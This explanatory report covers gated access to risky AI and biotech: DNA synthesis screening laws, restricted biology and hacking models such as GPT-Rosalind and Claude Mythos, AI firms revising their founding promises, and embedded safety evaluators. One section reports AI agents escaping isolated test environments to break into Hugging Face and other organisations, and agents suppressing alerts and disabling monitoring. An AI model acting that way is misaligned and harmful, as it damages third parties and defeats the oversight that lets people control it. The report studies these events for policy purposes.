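Unusually, the researchers also planned for IBBIS closing, in which case another trusted organisation is to take responsibility for the material. That successor could be more lenient or more secretive, and the scientists who depend on the data would have little say in choosing it. Microsoft, where Wittmann and Horvitz work, gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the scheme indefinitely, so IBBIS has less financial incentive to approve applicants. But IBBIS is not fully independent of the research, since one of its staff,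 Tessa Alexanian, helped to write the paper. As with any gated download, IBBIS also cannot recall a leaked file.

### The case for mandatory screening

Screening DNA orders is voluntary in most places. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces its development through a series of reactions by companies and the US government after scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. A careful company checks the customer, as a bank does, as well as the order.

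The main argument for a legal duty to screen is that a customer whom one company refuses can try another that doesn't screen. Voluntary screening also puts careful companies at a disadvantage, since they pay for checks that their competitors avoid. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a common rule would remove this disadvantage and make screening cheaper through economies of scale. AI adds urgency because it can design sequences that don't resemble known threats. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues that lawmakers need to make screening compulsory and that screening technology also has to improve. In June 2026, life scientists, technologists and former White House officials signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to HEAL Security's *In Support of Mandatory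 Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

Under a legal duty to screen, false alarms would delay honest research, small companies would find compliance harder than large ones, and customers would have to trust more outsiders with their trade secrets. Screening also would not prevent misuse by approved customers. It would not have stopped the anthrax letters if Ivins sent them, or the shipments from Dugway. But because screening applies to a physical product, a company can refuse an order before any harm occurs.

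In the United States, a 2024 framework told scientists with federal funding to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to add enforcement to the framework and to develop a strategy for research without federal funding, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. But the government then paused the framework without replacing it, according to *AI Can Already Evade DNA Synthesis Screening*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

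Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar have proposed a bill, which Cotton introduced on 29 January 2026. *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) reports that it would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening of orders and customers. Companies would be audited, and the government would keep a list of sequences of concern. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (PolicyRisk, 2026) lists maximum fines of $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation. The fines would make ignoring the rules riskier, but whoever keeps the list would become another custodian, with the power to decide which research faces extra checks.

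The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025. It would impose screening and reporting duties on certain high-risk products and also cover machines that let laboratories make DNA themselves, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. Those machines matter because a laboratory that has one does not need to order DNA from a company. Health ministers first debated the regulation on 16 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*, and the European Parliament was then still preparing its position.

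The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* has been in place since October 2024, but following it is voluntary. In August 2026, unnamed sources said ministers were considering legislation, and that one option was to amend existing laws to require screening, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

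### A restricted AI model for biology

AI developers have begun to vet biologists too. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a model for biology and drug discovery that only approved organisations may use. OpenAI first offered access to US companies, then opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September. Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved users in a secure environment. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna.

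Like the Select Agent Program, the scheme approves an organisation and makes it responsible for the people inside. But OpenAI owns the model, chooses the customers and earns money from them, whereas the officials who approve a laboratory do not profit from its work. Even a trustworthy scientist would struggle to qualify without an institution. OpenAI softened this by giving everyone a free tool that connects its ordinary models to more than 50 biological databases and other scientific tools.

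OpenAI reported that GPT-Rosalind beat its general model, GPT-5.4, on 6 of 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of research tasks. That suggests a modest overall advantage, but the test measures usefulness in research, not the ability to cause harm, so the added risk from wider release could be larger or smaller. Someone who gets a dangerous design from any model, including one that nobody controls, still needs to have the DNA made. Mandatory screening of DNA orders would therefore cover users whom OpenAI never vets.

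## AI developers and their founding promises

OpenAI decides which biologists may use GPT-Rosalind, so the public has to rely on OpenAI as well as on the biologists. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published promises about how they would handle AI and have since changed them.

A company may drop a promise because it has learned something or because the promise has become too expensive to keep. The two look alike from outside, since a company under pressure can usually find a respectable reason. As a rough test, a change that costs the company money is better evidence of learning than one that earns it money.

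The table compares earlier promises with later positions. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2016: "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way" | Absent from its 2018 tax filing |
| OpenAI | 2018: "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI | Absent from its principles of April 2026 |
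| OpenAI | 2019: a cap on investors' returns | 2025: no cap |
| Anthropic | 2023: pause if safety measures fall behind the models | 2026: no promise to pause without a significant lead over competitors |
| Google | 2018: no AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | 2025: no list of forbidden uses |

### From open research to paid access

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory whose founders included Sam Altman and Elon Musk. They encouraged researchers to publish their work and promised to share any patents with the world. The table's line about openness comes from the tax filings that Fortune (2026) compared year by year. The programmer Simon Willison, who tracked the same filings, noted that the line disappeared in 2018.

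In that year's Charter, OpenAI explained that it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, though it still meant to share safety research. The explanation is easier to believe because OpenAI had no product to protect at the time.

OpenAI first acted on this concern in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text. It published a small version and withheld the largest, fearing that people would use it for spam, fake news and impersonation. It released bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer scientists from Brown University had already built a copy with about $50,000 of computing, so OpenAI's lead lasted only about six months. Some researchers called the delay a publicity stunt, but OpenAI relaxed the restriction as evidence came in.

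OpenAI's later secrecy is harder to attribute to caution alone, because it also protected a business. The company offered GPT-3 in 2020 only as a service, and soon charged for it. When it launched GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition as well as safety.

### A board that could dismiss the chief executive

OpenAI decided in 2019 that it needed billions of dollars for computing, and set up a for-profit arm under the non-profit's control. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI said at the time that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise. The non-profit's board had three employees and five outsiders.

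On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and gave few details. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many employees also expected to profit from a planned share sale that the crisis put at risk. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

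A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that the previous board had removed Altman as chief executive because trust had broken down, not because it was worried about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board, including about the launch of ChatGPT. Outsiders cannot fully settle who was right. Either way, the directors had the legal power to remove him but could not make the removal last once the staff and the main investor opposed it.

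### The 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI next tried to remove the non-profit's control altogether, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorneys general protect charitable assets, so OpenAI needed the consent of those in Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it operated. Both resisted, and OpenAI had a strong reason to compromise because half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on restructuring.

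In the version that both states accepted in October 2025, the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The Foundation owns 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and investors and employees the other 47%, according to *OpenAI completes its for-profit recapitalization*. The Foundation's control comes from its right to appoint and remove the company's directors, not from its minority stake.

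In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, put the holding of OpenAI's non-profit Foundation at about $130 billion and argued that the Foundation now had a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. That is true if OpenAI does moderately well, because the old arrangement paid investors first, up to a cap. But if AGI makes the company extraordinarily rich, the Foundation has given up nearly everything above that cap in exchange for about a quarter of the company and a right to further shares.

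The attorneys general also obtained safeguards. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a product's release, and within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors had to be people who did not also sit on the company's board. If the same people sat on both boards, the Foundation would in effect be supervising itself, and two separate directors only slightly reduce this problem. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) also reports a commitment to stay in California, which keeps OpenAI within that state's jurisdiction.

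Musk, who put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and now runs a competitor, sued over its shift toward profit. In May 2026 a nine-person jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune pointed out that the jury did not consider whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. The case shows how a time limit on lawsuits can protect an institution that changes gradually.

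OpenAI's new principles of April 2026 leave out the promise to step aside for a safer rival. That promise was always weak, because OpenAI itself would have judged whether a rival was safe enough and close enough to AGI. Altman's explanation is closer to the founders' idea of broad access. According to Euronews (2026), he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer is to share the technology so that nobody holds the ring. But OpenAI mostly offers its leading models through structured access, so it still decides who may use them.

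The filing for 2024 dropped the word "safely" from the mission. This looks worse than it is, because the shorter wording matches the 2018 Charter, which had a separate section on safety. The filing also dropped the phrase about being free of the need for financial return, and that change reflects what had happened to the company.

### Anthropic's trust and its promise to pause

Former OpenAI employees, several of whom had disagreed with its direction, founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and in 2023 it described an extra safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees own no shares in the company. They elect some of its directors, and that number rises in stages to a majority.

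The trustees therefore influence Anthropic by choosing the people who choose its chief executive, but they cannot order the company to withhold a model. They pick their own successors, so investors cannot fill the trust, but nobody outside it can correct a poor choice. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, so more of its owners may now have invested mainly for the return. The trust has never faced a revolt like the one that defeated OpenAI's directors.

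Anthropic's best-known promise, made in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, was to stop training more powerful models whenever its safety measures could not keep up. The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen this commitment in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state being about to cause a catastrophe. A rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and under it Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

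Anthropic gave several reasons. It had been unclear from tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, a problem Anthropic could only have discovered by trying. One company could not achieve some of the strictest security measures alone. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace. This last argument may be correct, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors. Since then, it had come to have more to lose by stopping. The new policy does add regular public reports on risk, which give outsiders more to check than a promise about a future emergency did.

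### Google's list of forbidden uses

Google wrote its list in 2018 under pressure from staff rather than investors, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. DeepMind, the laboratory Google bought in 2014, had an older commitment, because its founders had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of the sale.

Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, and James Manyika, a Google executive, explained that democracies should lead the global competition in AI. The new principles call for human oversight, respect for international law, and benefits that substantially outweigh the risks. The world had become more dangerous since 2018, and a person could sincerely change his mind about helping democratic armies. The change also let Google compete for military contracts that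 it had ruled out. Hassabis ran DeepMind before and after the change.

### When a developer's own agents get out

Good intentions also don't help if a developer can't control its technology. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not realize until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

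OpenAI invited two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that they spent six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

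At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests, some of them as early as April. The models were supposed to be confined to the tests. Vetting customers would not have prevented the intrusions, because no customer was involved.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and broken the state's unfair competition law. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from practices he considers risky. The suit also cites OpenAI's own report that agents it used internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring,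 according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that every major laboratory has the same problem and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

No court has yet ruled on these allegations. But Bonta had approved OpenAI's new structure only a year earlier, partly because of its safety commitments. The structure evidently did not give him enough influence over how OpenAI ran its tests, so he went to court.

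### Binding the next management

A company's public-benefit status only weakly constrains its future managers. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding, not members of the public, can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose. Shareholders can also vote to abandon the status.

Outside evaluators who work within the company could find out much more. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to admit such "embedded evaluators", and Altman promised that OpenAI would match him with "employee-like access". Anthropic acted first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The team's six members have company computers and office space. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to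 a colleague working on the same risks, except about customers' data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

An earlier review was done on weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to block publication, though it removed nothing. In November, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data and partly disagreed with the company. It concludes that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, as Anthropic had said, but that they might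 plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. A developer gives up some control when it allows an outsider to publish such a disagreement.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", he said, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Bank examiners also answer to a government, and the bank cannot dismiss them. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, is less independent than METR because Anthropic pays it and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

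OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors. Its terms differ considerably from Anthropic's, as the three arrangements with the most detailed published terms show.

| Evaluator | Time and access | Staff they may talk to | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, access close to that of the company's risk staff | Employees generally, outside a few barred subjects | No veto, limited redactions |
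| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, access set by the task | Staff approved in advance, others through OpenAI | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, a handful of models | Researchers approved in advance | Nothing on models that OpenAI keeps internal |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must also approve Transluce's staff. But Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will report every access request that OpenAI turns down. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee. Those findings may matter more than what the public reads if the committee is willing to use its power to stop a release.

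Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact in some other way, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It can, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme as something nobody had forced on OpenAI but thought it fell short of Altman's pledge, a view the published terms support. Transluce's staff were due to start only in early December, so the programme is too new to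 judge by its results.

Outside evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is right, staff who cannot tell which conversations are safe will probably talk to evaluators less.

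Whistleblower law covers only part of this. OpenAI used to make departing staff promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. It abandoned the practice in 2024 after journalists exposed it. A California law in force since January 2026 protects employees of leading AI developers who assess serious safety risks. Their employers may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to responsible managers. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A private evaluator is not an authority, so the law would not clearly protect an employee who reported a danger to one.

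Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI now doubt that anyone can safely release the models they are building. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought researchers could solve control, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety. The sources were anonymous, and there were too few of them to show how common these views are among thousands of staff. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security, and that it might hold back even against its own interests.

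One proposal is to keep the most capable models inside the companies and sell only products built on them. The companies would still run the kind of unreleased model that attacked Hugging Face. An evaluator working under Transluce's current terms could not tell the public what it found.

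## Restricted release of cyber-capable AI models in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for hacking, and attributed its skill at security work to its skill at programming. A model that understands complex software well enough to change it can also find the mistakes in it. The company said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't know about and so have had no time to fix.

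Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* argued that Mythos Preview stood out because it could find software flaws and also exploit them without human help, potentially within minutes or hours. Exploiting a flaw takes human experts a lot of time, which helps explain why attackers have historically exploited only 5–6% of discovered vulnerabilities. If a model did the work, many more governments and criminal groups could carry out such attacks, while organisations often take weeks or months to install a fix.

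In May, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model. In June, it predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic therefore presented the restriction as a temporary way to give defenders some lead time.

### How Project Glasswing works

The 11 outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Fortune (2026) reported that partners could scan their own systems and open-source code, and were to share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

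Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. After using up its credits, a partner paid $25 for every million tokens (pieces of words) it sent to the model and $125 for every million it received. If the first 50 partners had divided the credits equally, each would have had about $2 million.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. BT was the first British firm to join publicly (Hale, 2026, *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*). Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements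 before using the model.

The partners later moved to a successor, Claude Mythos 5, though a US export directive interrupted access in June. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security, without getting direct access to the model. A customer receives a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic planned to build Mythos 5 into other companies' security products in the same way.

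This arrangement removes much of the danger of an open-ended conversation with the model. But a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker, and anyone can copy open-source code, so Anthropic still has to make sure customers scan only code they are responsible for.

Since October, verified security professionals have also been able to apply for Mythos 5.1 through the Cyber Verification Program. The program has three tiers of access and is open to customers on any paid plan, according to Anthropic (2026). Glasswing continues, mainly for organisations that protect critical infrastructure. In six months, Anthropic moved from a short list of partners to an approach much closer to OpenAI's.

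### OpenAI's larger programme

OpenAI gave qualifying defenders tiered access to GPT-5.4-Cyber through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for thousands of defenders, according to the Lawfare article *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026). OpenAI called its approach "controlled acceleration". Axios reported that OpenAI later gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails so that they could hunt for bugs and study malware. Through another programme, Daybreak, OpenAI has offered vetted security teams GPT-6 Cyber, which it trained to find and exploit flaws.

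The two companies' numbers are hard to compare, because a bank with hundreds of security staff counts as one Glasswing partner. Under Glasswing, Anthropic vetted the organisation and relied on it to control its employees, so the main weakness was a careless or dishonest employee. OpenAI vets individuals, which lets in researchers without a large employer but also makes it easier for an impostor with convincing documents to get access.

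### What the scans found

By 22 May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Outsiders can't check this total, since most of it comes from companies examining their own private code. A few partners gave details. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Firefox's code is public, so outsiders can examine those fixes.

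Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By 22 May, reviewers, mostly at six security firms hired by Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic projected from this that the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which is reasonable if the unchecked ones resemble the checked ones.

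Repairs were much slower. Maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after open-source projects, had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Many reports were recent, and Anthropic thought its count left out some repairs that maintainers had not announced. But it also said that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

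Anthropic (2026) has since published larger figures on a public dashboard. They cover flaws of every severity that its various models found.

| Open-source findings on 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without independent review | 3,225 |
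| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic had not sent reviewed reports for more than 4,000 confirmed flaws. Other people had already reported some of these, but Anthropic says it has held back many of the rest because it lacks the capacity to report them.

In the harsher *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counts only 217 repairs, the number marked as fixed in Anthropic's list of individual findings, compared with 629 on the dashboard. Garrity also found 442 entries attributable to Anthropic in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, about 0.5% of the year's entries, and knew of attacks using only two. He took this as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But attacks would also be rare if maintainers were fixing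 the flaws first, and attackers have had little time to use the newest ones.

Garrity's evidence from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is more damaging. Of the 34 Anthropic reports that curl's maintainers had published, they had rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and not yet decided on nine. This casts doubt on Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real, although the two figures measure different things. The outside firms count a bug as real even if somebody else has already reported it or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it. Anthropic also now sends many reports that no person has checked. It said in October that it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

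In June, the well-known computer security writer Bruce Schneier complained that outsiders could not check the results. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was in effect asking people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. One reader replied that he couldn't know this without the data he said was missing. The UK's AI Security Institute did find that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep attacks, but these test the ability to attack systems more than the ability to find bugs.

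Anthropic has good reason for secrecy, since publishing an unpatched flaw shows attackers where to look. It has partly answered Schneier with a public ledger of fingerprints, one for each finding it has reported or plans to report. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. This prevents the company from quietly rewriting a finding, but it doesn't show that the finding was serious, and it doesn't cover the 10,000 flaws in the partners' own software.

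In October, Anthropic (2026) admitted that Glasswing had not brought "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" and announced new programmes for infrastructure and open-source software.

### The vendor breach and EternalBlue

At least one group got unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors within weeks of the launch, according to Just Security. A custodian's security also depends on its suppliers, as Symantec found when outside companies did a poor job of checking certificate applicants on its behalf.

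Far more harm followed when the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost a hacking tool called EternalBlue. It exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing that let an attacker take over a computer without the user clicking on anything. Former officials told the Washington Post that the NSA had used the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. Some officials had worried about what would happen if the tool leaked, but it produced valuable intelligence.

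A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool, EternalBlue. The NSA then warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017. The group published EternalBlue on 14 April, and on 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. It disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 health service trusts, led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments, and cost the health service about £92 million. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, another attack, NotPetya, spread partly through EternalBlue and caused more than $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate.

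WannaCry's victims had 59 days to install Microsoft's fix, so the NSA's silence was not the only cause. But if the agency had disclosed the flaw five years earlier, most computers in use in 2017 would probably have received the fix in a routine update or come with a version of Windows without the flaw.

The NSA kept its flaw secret in order to use it, whereas Anthropic wants the flaws it has found repaired but can't get them checked and reported fast enough. Its records hold nearly 33,000 possible vulnerabilities that it has not reported. Even if most are trivial or false, the rest would be valuable to anyone who stole them, whatever Anthropic's reason for holding them.

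Keeping a flaw secret also gives less protection when other models can find it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that such rediscovery is becoming more common. For flaws it reports from January 2027, the company will therefore normally wait 30 days instead of 90 before making a serious flaw public, and 45 days for the rest. It will also publish full technical details 30 days after a fix appears instead of 45. Organisations that install fixes as slowly as WannaCry's victims did would still be exposed by then. But if attackers are likely to find the flaw anyway, a longer wait mostly keeps information from defenders.

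### Who chooses, and who is left out

Organisations that wanted Mythos Preview spent two months lobbying Anthropic for it, according to Axios. No voter or regulator had appointed the company to decide who should get access. Just Security reported that European allies, largely left out of the first round, were asking why a private American firm should make decisions so important to their national security. Even people who agree that "defenders" should get access first may disagree about who they are. An American company might think first of the cloud providers its customers use, while a small country might think of its own cybersecurity agency.

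Anthropic responded to criticism by admitting more organisations and promising to widen access further. It said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Wider access addresses the complaint that too few people had it, but Anthropic still decides who gets it first. OpenAI's preference for objective criteria and automated checks is a better answer to the complaint about favouritism, as long as outsiders can see how OpenAI applies them.

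Schools, small hospitals and local utilities are harder to help. Developers argue that repairing widely shared software protects everyone who uses it, but it protects only users who install the repair, and some hospitals run machines too old to receive patches. A Just Security article predicted that many weaker organisations would move their systems to a few large companies with early access to the best models. The systems might be safer there, but a failure at one of those companies would affect more people.

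Ee and Kraprayoon think that neither developer has a concrete plan for these organisations. They are not opponents of restriction, having proposed a scheme much like Glasswing in 2025. They compare restricting access to a lockdown in a pandemic, which gains time but is wasted unless somebody uses that time to make and distribute a vaccine. They want a government-backed programme with three parts:

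- Triage would decide whom to help first. One way is to start with companies that already protect many customers, and another is to start where an attack would do the most damage, such as power and water systems.
- Translation would turn a model into a tool that a water company can safely use. National laboratories could test it on a digital copy of the control system before it touches the real one. A US health research agency is already spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals, partly with such copies.
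- Distribution would send engineers to work alongside the staff of organisations that can't afford to hire them, including organisations in allied countries.

Governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, since security companies have little reason to design products for small and scattered customers. The proposal would cost public money and take time to organise, perhaps more than the restriction provides. Anthropic has adopted a small part of it. Its October programme for critical infrastructure supplies models, threat research and on-site engineers, and its free OSS Scanner checks open-source projects that ask for it. But the scanner shifts some of the checking onto volunteers, as curl's maintainers found.

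### The interests of the company that chooses

Selective access also has commercial benefits. Axios pointed out that it lets Anthropic and OpenAI keep hacking tools away from criminals while charging approved customers for them. Amazon and Google, two of Glasswing's launch partners, invest in Anthropic and sell its models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access could give them an advantage over rivals that Anthropic left out.

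This doesn't show that Anthropic chose badly. A neutral official would probably also have picked Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because their software is so widely used. The credits and donations also cost Anthropic money, though credits cost less to supply than their face value and can win long-term customers. Favouritism would be easier to detect among less obvious applicants, such as two similar security start-ups, only one of which is already a customer.

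Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues more broadly that restricting access concentrates power in a few companies and US agencies and draws attention away from making computer systems harder to attack. While officials worried about Mythos, the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. The article accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind. Its main concern is the precedent, which a less scrupulous company could use to decide who gets AI and what answers they receive.

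Restriction and resilience can be pursued together, since Glasswing pays for some of the repairs that the Stimson Center wants, but they compete if governments assume that restricting a model solves the problem. Ee and Kraprayoon add that restriction makes a developer's claims harder to verify, so the public may struggle to tell when a restriction is no longer worthwhile.

### What a fair procedure would need

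A fair procedure would start with published criteria. Anthropic looked for organisations on which a successful attack could be catastrophic, but applicants can't tell from that word how much harm is enough. A number would be easier to argue about. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its new partners, an attack could affect 100 million people, but using that figure as a strict threshold would favour the largest organisations. A water company serving half a million people would fail the test even if nobody in the area had another supply. A second route could cover smaller organisations whose failure would endanger lives. The developer should also publish its security conditions so that applicants can prepare.

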